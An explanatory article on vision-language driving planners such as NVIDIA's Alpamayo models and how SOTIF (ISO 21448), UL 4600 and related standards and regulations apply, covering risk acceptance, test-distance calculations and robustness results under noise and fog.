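# Vision-language driving planners under SOTIF and UL 4600

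## What is a vision-language driving planner, and which safety standards apply to it?

A vision-language driving planner is a driving model built on a pretrained vision-language model, a neural network trained on very large collections of images and text. It takes in camera images and language and outputs a driving decision or a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. In industry, planners that output the action itself are usually called vision-language-action (VLA) models.

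The two standards most relevant to whether such a planner is safe enough for the road are ISO 21448 and UL 4600. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns the risk from a system that works as built but performs inadequately, or is incompletely specified, for the situation. UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous product is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Both standards were developed when most driving systems were designed quite differently.

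### From modules to a single model

In that older design, engineers split driving into modules. A sensing module turns camera, radar and lidar signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 22 metres ahead moving right at 4 metres per second. A prediction module estimates where each object will soon be, a planning module picks a path among them, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The interfaces between these modules can be checked because people designed them. For example, a test team can count how often the sensing module misses a cyclist at 22 metres without considering how the planning module would have responded.

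End-to-end driving removes those interfaces by training one network to map sensor data to the car's motion. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the first model in its Alpamayo family, NVIDIA writes that the industry is moving to this design, but that such systems remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where the training data contain few examples. To address this, NVIDIA starts with a model that already has general knowledge from images and text, and trains it to generate reasoning in words before it generates a path.

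### One input, followed through the model

For example, when a car approaches a lane half closed by roadwork cones, the first Alpamayo model by default receives four frames from each of four cameras, covering the last 0.4 seconds, and a record of the car's recent motion. It can also receive text, such as a user's command.

A vision encoder cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and condenses them into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels, the paper's example, becomes 160 tokens, so sixteen such images make 2,560. More tokens mean a slower response, and NVIDIA therefore also tried encoders that compress much harder. One of them represents all cameras at a given moment in 288 tokens, however many cameras there are; another cuts the count by up to twenty times. Driving metrics held up in both cases. Still, those metrics average over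 many scenes, and they cannot show whether one half-hidden cone survived the compression. No later stage can recover what the encoder has dropped.

The text goes into the same sequence as the images and the motion history. In the paper's notation, the model learns to continue

$$[o_{\text{image}},\ o_{\text{egomotion}},\ \text{Reason},\ \tau],$$

where the two $o$ terms are the observations, Reason is the written reasoning and $\tau$ is the trajectory. Each part depends on everything before it. The sequence has a fixed order, but it has no wall between an instruction and an observation: a passenger's words and the words on a roadside board both reach the trajectory through the same network. A modular planner, which receives an object list, has no such path for stray words unless someone builds one.

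The planner then produces its reasoning, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. For the cones, the reasoning might be that the car should move left across the lane line because cones block the right half of the lane. Under NVIDIA's rules, each training example names at most one decision about speed, from a closed list of seven such as "yield", and at most one about position, from a closed list of eight such as "lane change". It may cite only causes that the cameras had already recorded at that moment. Earlier datasets often broke these rules with empty advice to be cautious or explanations based on later events. The set of possible causes is open, so an engineer can list every decision the planner may make but not every reason it may give.

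A second, smaller network, the action expert, produces the trajectory: 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, reaching 6.4 seconds ahead. It starts from random noise and refines it in steps. NVIDIA found that training directly on positions made the model sensitive to sensor noise, so the model predicts an acceleration $a^i$ and a curvature $\kappa^i$ for each step $i$, and simple vehicle equations turn these into speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and position $x$:

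$$v^{i+1} = v^i + \Delta T\, a^i, \qquad \theta^{i+1} = \theta^i + \Delta T\, \kappa^i v^i + \tfrac{\Delta T^2}{2}\,\kappa^i a^i,$$

$$x^{i+1} = x^i + \Delta T\,\frac{u^i + u^{i+1}}{2}, \qquad u^i = v^i\cos\theta^i,$$

where $u$ is the forward part of the speed and $\Delta T$ is 0.1 seconds. The same formula, with a sine in place of the cosine, gives the sideways position. A car going straight at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared is, one step later, 0.99 metres further on and moving at 9.8 metres per second. The equations keep the path physically drivable. They do nothing to keep it safe, since a smooth curve into the cones satisfies them as well as a smooth curve around them.

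The model also samples its output, so the same scene with a different random seed can yield different reasoning and a different path. NVIDIA's example code for a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, samples the reasoning text with moderate randomness and fixes the seed, which makes the run repeatable. An ordinary low-level controller then steers the car along the resulting path.

How far the written reasoning explains the planned path remains an open question for any safety argument. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, to make the two more consistent, and measured a 37% improvement, but the design does not guarantee that they agree in any given case. Compared with a version that output only trajectories, *Alpamayo-R1* planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and came dangerously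 close to other road users 25% less often. In road tests it took 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

### The Alpamayo family, and who else has such planners

NVIDIA publishes the trained weights of these models, so outsiders can run and modify them. The family has grown quickly:

| Model | Made public | Parameters | Text it takes in | Intended place |
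|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano (formerly Alpamayo-R1) | January 2026 | 10 billion | User commands | Data centre |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | March 2026 | 10 billion | Commands, navigation guidance, questions | Data centre |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Announced May 2026, weights in August | 34 billion | Commands, navigation guidance, questions | Data centre |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | Late 2026 | 2 billion | Navigation text, questions | In the car |

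Developers use the larger models mainly to train smaller ones that run in the vehicle. In this process, called distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The truck-software company PlusAI, for instance, compresses a 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo model into one with half a billion parameters, according to AutoConnectedCar's *NVIDIA Autonomous News* (2026). Test results for the teacher are, on their own, weak evidence of how the student will drive.

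Another reason to read published scores with care is that some count only the best of several sampled paths, while a car can follow only one. NVIDIA reports an error of 0.911 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super on 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, using the best of six paths. Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, which is less than a third of the size, reached 0.916 metres.

Alpamayo 2 Edge is the first model in the family meant to run in the vehicle. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it generates reasoning only when needed, to save computation during routine driving. (An AI-generated summary on the same page gives the delay from camera image to trajectory as 160 to 190 milliseconds.) This somewhat weakens one of the family's main selling points, that engineers can inspect the reasoning when they validate safety. There may be no reasoning to inspect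 for routine stretches, and the model determines which stretches are routine.

Chinese carmakers already sell cars that use vision-language planners for driver assistance. Li Auto began delivering its VLA model to customers in 2025. XPeng is on its second generation. The motoring account 车市新探 (2026) credits it with a 16.2% lower collision rate in *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？*, a post on the portal Sina, but gives no baseline or test conditions.

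Most of NVIDIA's customers are still at the planning stage. *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter, October 2026) lists Volvo Cars and Mercedes-Benz among the companies building on Alpamayo software. The ride-hailing company Bolt wants to deploy at least 25,000 Lucid cars with the software across Europe, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027. None of these projects was a full commercial service at the time. Some companies use only NVIDIA's computers and sensors, sold as Hyperion, with their own driving software, so a Hyperion contract doesn't prove that a company uses a vision-language planner. In its August 2026 overview of the Alpamayo family, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

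### Automation levels and the operational design domain

The consequences of a planner's mistake depend on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within its conditions, so it must bring the car to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system can drive by itself wherever a human driver could.

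A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is specified to work. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, at speeds below 60 km/h, in any weather milder than heavy snow. The developer doesn't claim that the system will work outside its ODD, and the system has to recognise when it reaches the boundary and respond.

Safety can thus depend much more on the same planner at Level 4 than at Level 2. If a Level 2 system misjudges the half-closed lane, an attentive driver may still brake. At Level 4, the car acts on the planner's error unless other equipment in the car catches it. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo as a basis for Level 4 vehicles, while the planners that Chinese customers use today work mostly at Level 2.

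### What each standard covers

No single standard covers the whole of such a system. Six documents matter most.

| Document | Subject | Edition and revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety: hazards from electronics or software that malfunction | Second edition, 2018; under revision, with comments on a working draft of Part 9 closed in March 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | SOTIF: hazards from gaps in the specification or limits in performance, including foreseeable misuse | First edition, June 2022; second edition a working draft since July 2026 |
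| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles | First edition, 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI elements in road vehicles | First edition, December 2024; proposal for a Part 2 abandoned in March 2026 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4 | First edition, 2025 |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |

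ISO 26262, the oldest of these standards, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour but not "the nominal performance" of electronic systems, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* states. This limit explains why the other standards exist. If a loose cable blanks the front camera as the car nears the cones, that is a fault, and ISO 26262 applies. If the camera and computer work perfectly but the planner mistakes the closed lane for an open one, nothing has malfunctioned, because the network did what its training made it do.

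ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills that gap. It covers Levels 1 to 5 and any function that relies on complex sensors and algorithms for situational awareness. Under the standard, the planner's shortcoming in the cone example is a functional insufficiency, and the standard provides a method for finding such insufficiencies and judging the risk that remains. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Both exclusions matter for a planner that responds to language, because anyone can write text for it to read. The second edition may change them, but so far the scope text for the new working draft keeps both word for word.

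ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds what the other two lack on machine learning, with chapters on datasets, testing, safety analysis, assurance arguments and retraining after release. It only partly fits a vision-language planner, because its guidance on deriving detailed safety requirements deals with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, whereas an Alpamayo model also goes through broad pretraining and reinforcement learning. A proposed Part 2, which was to hold general requirements, would likewise have covered "established and well-understood classes" of machine learning without going into particular methods. ISO dropped that proposal on 16 March 2026. A different project has since begun under the same working group, and DIN, the German standards body, lists it as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle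 AI safety*, with a start date of 2 June. It is meant to produce a technical report, a type of ISO document that informs and sets no requirements.

The ISO documents mostly organise engineering work by the kind of cause, whether a fault, an insufficiency or an attack. UL 4600 instead requires an argument that the finished product is safe, covering every cause, so the argument must also address hazards that fall between two ISO scopes. UL 4600 was written for products that operate without human supervision, so it fits a Level 4 robotaxi better than driver assistance.

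### What the law demands

All six documents are voluntary in themselves. Companies follow them because customers ask for them in contracts, courts may treat them as a measure of good practice, and regulators may accept them as evidence. Binding rules have now started to come from two sources.

China's standard, GB 44721-2026, is the firmer of the two. The GB prefix marks it as a mandatory national standard, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, except automated parking systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must test in simulation, on closed sites and on roads, and must design the user interaction to prevent misuse and abuse. The benchmark is a qualified and attentive human driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars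 unveiled* (2026). If the driver of a Level 3 car ignores a request to take over, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre on its own.

According to the motoring account 车市新探, the standard also requires a safety case containing the hazard analysis, ODD limits, fault responses, test data and user-interaction logic. Inspectors would examine the company's safety processes and the safety case, then run confirmation tests. Manufacturers would also be barred, according to the same account, from using cars already delivered to customers as test platforms. The account is a weak source for the details, but its outline agrees with the official summaries.

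GB 44721-2026 does not cover Level 2 systems, which include most of the vision-language planners now on Chinese roads. According to China Daily, 70.5% of new passenger cars sold in China in the first half of 2026 had Level 2 assistance, for which regulators have introduced separate standards this year.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum approved rules for automated driving systems in two instruments, which reports often confuse. The rules require an audited safety management system, credible test environments, monitoring after deployment and on-board recording of safety data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation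 No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to the 1958 agreement.

Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the global technical regulation yet binds manufacturers on its own. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News (2026) expected entry into force in about a month, but the formal notice on Regulation No. 185 sets a longer timetable. The United Nations (2026) sent the regulation to member countries on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. As of December 2026 it is still a draft, and it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The global technical regulation takes effect only as countries write it into their own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada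 to update its vehicle standards over the coming years.

The Chinese and UN rules both require the manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 defines SOTIF in almost the same words, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. For a developer seeking approval of a vision-language planner, the voluntary standards contain the most developed methods for showing this, whether or not the law names them.

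## How does SOTIF turn a known limitation into an accepted risk?

Every driving planner has limitations, and ISO 21448 does not require a developer to remove them all. The developer has to work out how each limitation could injure someone, decide how often that would be tolerable, and collect evidence that it happens less often. The developer can release the system only if the residual risk, which is the risk left after all safety measures, is acceptable.

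### From a road sign to an injury

The standard is based on a causal chain, which ISO (2022) illustrates with an automated emergency brake. In the example, a car is driving on a highway when the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard.

The triggering condition is something in the scene that leads to the mistake, such as a large sign straight ahead where the road bends. It activates a functional insufficiency, here the perception algorithm's low accuracy, and the perception element reports a vehicle that does not exist. ISO calls such a wrong output from one element an output insufficiency. It contributes to hazardous behaviour, a term that applies only to the whole vehicle. In this example, the vehicle brakes "at X g for Y seconds". ISO does not specify X and Y, so the developer has to decide how hard and how long the car can brake before it endangers anyone.

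The hazard is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates, such as a car slowing abruptly in fast traffic. It becomes a hazardous event only in a scenario where it can hurt someone, such as when a van is close behind. Harm follows if nobody controls the situation, for example because the van's driver brakes too late. Harm here means injury to people, not damage to property.

A vision-language planner makes the middle steps of this chain hard to tell apart. Suppose the planner mistakes the half-closed lane from the earlier example for an open one. The model has no perception element whose report of "no cones" an engineer could check, so the first output to check, apart from the written reasoning, is the trajectory. By then the output insufficiency has almost become hazardous behaviour.

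ISO also distinguishes single-point insufficiencies, which lead directly to hazardous behaviour, from multiple-point ones, which do so only in combination with an insufficiency in another element. If nothing independent checks the planner's trajectory, every dangerous insufficiency in the planner is single-point.

### A gap in the specification or a limit in performance

A functional insufficiency can be an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. As an example of an insufficiency of specification, ISO gives an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process appropriately because nobody included it in the specification. Another example is an adaptive cruise control that follows too closely because its specification of the following distance is incomplete. In both cases, the engineers may have built exactly what the specification described.

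A performance insufficiency is a limit in technical capability, such as a sensor's range or a computer's speed. The emergency brake is an example because its perception was not accurate enough to tell a road sign from a car. Its specification presumably did not call for braking at signs.

A missing requirement and a performance insufficiency need different remedies. The uncommon sign needs a written requirement, while the emergency brake needs better perception. The two are harder to tell apart in a vision-language planner, which may respond sensibly to a sign that no specification covers if its pretraining data included similar signs. If it responds badly, the developer could call this a performance insufficiency, but without a written statement of the right response, a test team can't score the result consistently. I would therefore treat the missing requirement as the insufficiency to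 fix before any retraining.

A deeper problem with relying on the specification is that what society demands, what the engineers intend and what they write down can all differ, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out. ISO nonetheless defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality.

### Four scenario areas and nine clauses of work

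ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas, and the table adds roadwork examples.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: cones in daylight, which the planner passes correctly | Area 2: cones against low sun, which it sometimes misses |
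| Unknown | Area 4: an unfamiliar barrier that nobody has tested but the planner would handle | Area 3: a layout nobody has thought of, in which it would enter the closed lane |

The developer aims to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. When a test drive reveals a dangerous layout, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix moves it to Area 1. Nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, so the developer has to estimate its risk indirectly. Language probably makes Area 3 larger, because a planner that reads text and accepts spoken requests has many more possible inputs than one that receives an object list.

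Clauses 5 to 13 organise this work. The summary below draws on ISO's table of contents and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

| Clause | Work | For the half-closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify and design the function | State how the car should pass roadworks, and in which conditions |
| 6 | Identify hazards, evaluate them and set acceptance criteria | Decide how often the car may enter a closed lane |
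| 7 | Search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Examine low sun, fallen cones and worn markings |
| 8 | Modify the function where the risk is too high | Restrict its use near roadworks, for instance |
| 9 | Define the verification and validation strategy | Choose test methods and validation targets |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Run the low-sun cases in simulation and on a track |
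| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Drive long distances and record what nobody predicted |
| 12 | Evaluate whether the evidence is sufficient | Recommend or refuse release |
| 13 | Monitor the system in operation | Compare the rate in traffic with the estimate at release |

The clauses form a loop, because a modification under Clause 8 changes the specification and sends the developer back to Clause 5.

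Under Clause 6, a hazardous behaviour drops out of the analysis early if each hazard it causes is either controllable in general or harmless. The developer must document the evidence for this. Fewer behaviours drop out at Level 4 than at Level 2, because no supervising driver can control them.

Clause 7 sets two conditions for accepting a known limitation. The residual risk must be lower than the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. The second condition prevents a developer from relying on low average risk alone. For example, a planner's excellent record with everyone else would not make it acceptable for the planner to brake late for people in wheelchairs.

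Clause 10 fits a vision-language planner less well. It has separate subclauses for verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation, and then one for the integrated system. When one network does both sensing and planning, a developer has to show in some other way that the planner detected the cones.

### From a tolerable rate to a test distance

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk the developer judges reasonable, such as no more than one injury per 100 million km. A validation target is a test result that supports the claim of having met that criterion, such as no unnecessary harsh braking in 30 million km of driving.

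ISO lists several rationales for choosing the criterion for accepting a risk. The new system might have to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one, or prevent more harm than it causes. The developer might have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or show that the system adds very little to the natural death rate.

ISO's example for the emergency brake starts from traffic statistics. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions, and the system may not brake without cause more often than such collisions occur. Betschinske and colleagues note that this limit is cautious because most unneeded braking does not end in a collision. But it is also generous, because the brake cannot prevent every rear-end collision it is credited with preventing.

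An annex to the standard takes account of the steps between behaviour and injury:

$$A_H = R_{HB}\cdot P(E\mid HB)\cdot P(C\mid E)\cdot P(S\mid C).$$

Here $A_H$ is the tolerable rate of harm and $R_{HB}$ is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other terms are the probabilities that the behaviour happens where it can hurt someone, that nobody can control the situation, and that the injury reaches a given severity.

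Suppose that the developer tolerates one injury per 100 million km from unneeded braking. Another vehicle is close behind in half of the cases, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 40% of those, and half of the collisions injure someone. The product of the three is 0.1, so the car may brake without cause ten times as often as it may injure someone, or once per 10 million km. (All these figures are invented.)

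How far must the car then drive to show this? If harsh braking happens at random at a rate $\lambda$ per kilometre, the probability of driving a distance $d$ without any is $e^{-\lambda d}$. The developer wants a planner that only just reaches the tolerable rate, or is worse, to have at most a small chance of passing. With a confidence level $C$, that chance is $1-C$, and so

$$e^{-\lambda d}\le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d\ge\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}.$$

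To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one event per 10 million km, the car must drive about 30 million km without an event, because $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3.0. A hundred test cars averaging 50 km/h for 20 hours a day would need 300 days. Testing directly for the injury rate, without the annex's decomposition, would take ten times as long.

The test distance depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. For the same tolerable rate, it would be 11 million km at 67% confidence and 46 million km at 99%. ISO's example uses 67%, according to Betschinske and colleagues, and the standard sets no minimum. Two companies could therefore follow the same annex and choose the same tolerable rate but test over very different distances.

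A single event before the end fails the test. The developer cannot make up for it by driving further, because each extension gives a bad planner another chance to pass by luck. Depending on how severe the behaviour could have been, the developer must modify the system and start a new test. The developer can instead decide in advance to allow one event, but this raises the required distance to about 47 million km.

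Good planners can also fail the event-free test. A planner that brakes without cause once every 30 million km on average is three times better than required, but has only a 37% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times better than required.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which requires events to be independent and to occur at a constant average rate. That is plausible for one car on varied roads, but much less so for a fleet running the same planner. If a badly placed sign on a commuter route causes harsh braking, every car that passes may brake there every day, while a test fleet that never uses the route would record none of these events.

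The system must also stay the same during the test. If the hundred test cars received monthly updates, they would use about ten different planners before completing their 30 million km. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can shift its behaviour significantly, and they found no standard method for counting evidence from earlier versions without adding uncertainty that nobody can measure.

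Replaying recorded sensor data through the new software can help. This method suits an emergency brake, which rarely acts, but a planner that steers continuously would soon take the car to a position from which the cameras had recorded no view of the road.

Finally, the test must represent real use, with routes, weather and traffic occurring about as often as they will for customers. For a vision-language planner, the same applies to the signs it reads and the requests people make, which professional test drivers probably phrase differently from a family on holiday.

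ISO's method originated in driver assistance. ISO wrote the standard's 2019 predecessor mainly for Levels 1 and 2 and cautioned that higher levels might need additional measures. At those higher levels, the required test distances become impractical because the driver no longer provides a safety margin. Betschinske and colleagues report that a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. That may be a realistic amount of testing to plan for, but it does not follow from the formula.

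Developers can shorten the test by estimating separately how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the planner then fails. Suppose cars meet cones against low sun once per 10,000 km. To stay within one failure per 10 million km, the planner may fail in at most one of every 1,000 such encounters. About 3,000 encounters without a failure would support this rate at 95% confidence, and a team could stage many of them on a track. This evidence could help justify accepting the known limitation as a risk, but the staged encounters must resemble real ones. The developer must also estimate how often these encounters occur on the road, and two estimates at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% confidence together.

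Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the test distance, including this one, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing. For instance, testing selected scenarios often relies on the system behaving smoothly between the tested points, so that success at 40 and 50 km/h implies success at 45. This assumption does not hold in general, and it is particularly risky for learned components, which Patel and colleagues note can behave inconsistently on similar inputs.

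### Criticisms of the method, and replies

Putze and colleagues found problems in the causal model. ISO uses "hazardous behaviour" to define a hazard, a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency, but never defines hazardous behaviour. The figures explain it through those same terms, which makes the definitions circular. They propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

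They also object that the initial risk evaluation ignores exposure, meaning how often people are in a situation where the behaviour could hurt them, and rates severity and controllability only as zero or not zero. Such a crude filter is defensible early on if it errs towards keeping hazards in the analysis, but the clauses on hazards, insufficiencies and test strategy never require a developer to quantify the risk later. This vagueness has legal consequences because, as Putze and colleagues report, complying with ISO 21448 is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment under German rules on autonomous vehicles.

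Their main criticism of the annex is that it follows one hazardous behaviour to one harm and treats the probabilities in between as known from field data. Several behaviours can cause the same injury, and the system influences the probabilities. A planner that prefers motorways will have trucks ahead of it more often. They propose adding up every identified combination of triggering condition $T$, hazardous behaviour $B$ and hazardous event $E$ that could lead to the harm $H$:

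$$P(H)\le\sum_{T,B,E}P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T).$$

This is a clear improvement because the tolerable risk is now divided among the low-sun cones and every other known cause. However, it requires much more evidence, and it assumes that the harm arises only from combinations the developer has identified, so it cannot cover Area 3.

The causal model also has no term for how long an element's output stays wrong, even though ISO's emergency-brake example gives the braking a duration. A perception system might check the road ten times a second and miss a stationary vehicle in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, fifteen in a row will practically never happen. If they come in runs, because a white trailer against a bright sky looks much the same from one image to the next, a system with the same error rate per image could miss the trailer for 1.5 seconds in nearly one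 approach in ten. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time.

The standard allows an acceptance criterion to include physical parameters that define when behaviour counts as hazardous. A developer can therefore set a limit on the length of a run of misses and count each longer run as one event, which also makes it more reasonable to assume that events are independent. For a planner that outputs trajectories, it is hard to decide when an output is wrong, because there is usually more than one safe path.

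A neural network may fail on an image because of some combination of background, noise and contrast that nobody can describe, so the developer may never find the triggering condition that Clause 7 calls for. However, a safety argument may not need the exact cause. The developer can divide the ODD into classes, such as roadworks at night in rain, measure the failure rate in each, and weight each rate by how often cars meet those conditions. This gives a usable estimate of risk but does little to help fix the planner, and a class with a low overall failure rate can still include a small group of scenes in which the planner nearly always fails.

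An average can also hide how severe the failures are. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested Alpamayo-R1 under disturbed inputs and found that two conditions with the same average error can differ materially in their share of severe failures. They argue that an ODD specification for such planners should state when the planner starts to fail and how severely.

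## What is a perception failure when the planner interprets the scene in language?

ISO 21448 calls for verifying sensing separately, which requires a sensing output that a test team can check. A vision-language planner produces no such output, so the team has to look for its perception failures elsewhere.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, derives requirements for a camera system that detects stop signs. It starts with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and divides this by the number the car is likely to encounter over that distance. The result is the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the final requirement is that the detector must find the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.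 The detector must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A test team can check both figures on labelled images, without a car.

Neither figure applies to a planner that outputs only written reasoning and a trajectory. The 95% figure also depends on a database in the modular design that collects detections over time. Hawkins's system can tolerate a detector that misses one frame in twenty because its decision component acts once the database holds enough detections. Alpamayo-R1, the NVIDIA planner described earlier, has no such database and works directly from the last 0.4 seconds of images.

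The developer also loses a way to diagnose failures. If the car drives past a stop sign, the developer cannot tell from the trajectory alone whether the planner missed the sign or detected it and planned badly. More training images of stop signs might fix missed detections but would do little to improve the planning.

Some planners answer questions about the scene, but a correct answer about a road sign does not show that the sign influenced the trajectory. Neither does a mention of the sign in the planner's written reasoning. A better test is to run the scene twice, once with the sign edited out, and compare the trajectories. If they are the same, the sign had no effect, but if the car had to stop for a queue anyway, this does not show whether the planner missed the sign.

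### Four kinds of failure

Some of the most important failures of a planner that interprets scenes in language do not fit clearly into either of ISO 21448's two categories, specification and performance.

| Failure | Example | Type of insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the scene | The planner treats the car ahead as irrelevant | Performance, if the specification covers the situation; otherwise specification |
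| Inventing objects | The planner brakes for a pedestrian who does not exist | Performance |
| Trusting expectations over the image | The planner reports a clear lane in fog because lanes are usually clear | Performance, often with a specification gap about what to do when the view is poor |
| Reasoning that does not drive the action | The explanation is to yield, but the trajectory continues | Specification, unless a requirement already states that the two must agree |

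*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) gives an example of Alpamayo-R1 misreading a scene. On clean images, the model's explanation was that it should keep its distance from the vehicle directly ahead. On the same images with added noise, its explanation was that it should keep its lane because nothing needed attention. The correct reading is obvious here, so the error is a performance insufficiency. Misreading an ambiguous instruction at a junction would point to a specification gap if the developer had never specified how to resolve the ambiguity.

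Invented objects are harder to test for than missed ones because they can appear in one run and not in the next. While building a dataset with general-purpose models, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DriveSOTIF*, asked three times whether an object was present in an image and got one "yes" and two "no" answers. A planner that samples its output could be just as inconsistent, so a test team needs to run each scene many times and report how often the planner invents an object.

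The evidence for the third failure comes from DriveBench, a benchmark of 12 vision-language models under 17 input conditions that Xie, Kong and colleagues published in 2025. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj's summary, when the images get worse, the models rely more on what they have learned from text about typical scenes than on the image. The failure is difficult to notice because the most likely description of a road is usually correct. That description is wrong mainly in unusual scenes, which are also the dangerous ones. Better training might reduce the problem, but the developer must also specify what the planner should do when the images are poor, such as slow down.

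Reasoning that does not affect the planner's action fits ISO's categories least well. A functional insufficiency must be able to contribute to hazardous behaviour, and a false explanation does not by itself change how the car drives. It becomes dangerous when something or someone relies on it, such as a monitoring system that checks the text or an engineer who reads it before approving a test run. A developer who plans to rely on explanations in this way should require them to match the trajectory.

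### Alpamayo-R1 with degraded images

Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both of NVIDIA, have published the most detailed test of these failures in Alpamayo-R1. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving clips, each with clean images and under eight disturbances, for a total of 15,968 disturbed runs. Four disturbances added random noise to every pixel, with a strength σ of 10, 30, 50 or 70. The other four darkened the images to 40% of their brightness, brightened them to 160%, or added light fog (visibility of about 500 metres) or dense fog (about 100 metres). Each disturbance affected all cameras at once.

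The main measure of accuracy was the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned points $\hat p_t$ and the points $p_t$ where the recorded car actually went:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert\hat p_t-p_t\rVert.$$

On clean images the error was 2.00 metres, compared with 6.32 metres for a simple calculation in which the car continues straight at its current speed. The strongest noise raised it to 2.30 metres and dense fog to 2.09. The planner therefore seems robust on average. The follow-up study of June 2026, *When and How Severely*, breaks these averages down by driving situation.

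In that study, Priyadershi and Frtunikj count a noise level as tolerable if the average error stays below 1.15 times the error on clean images. Across all clips, the limit is σ = 50. The table gives the limit for each situation. Its last column gives the share of severe failures, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Situation | Clips | Highest tolerable noise (σ) | Severe share of cases with a changed explanation |
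|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Right turn | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Moving slightly right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 13.6% |

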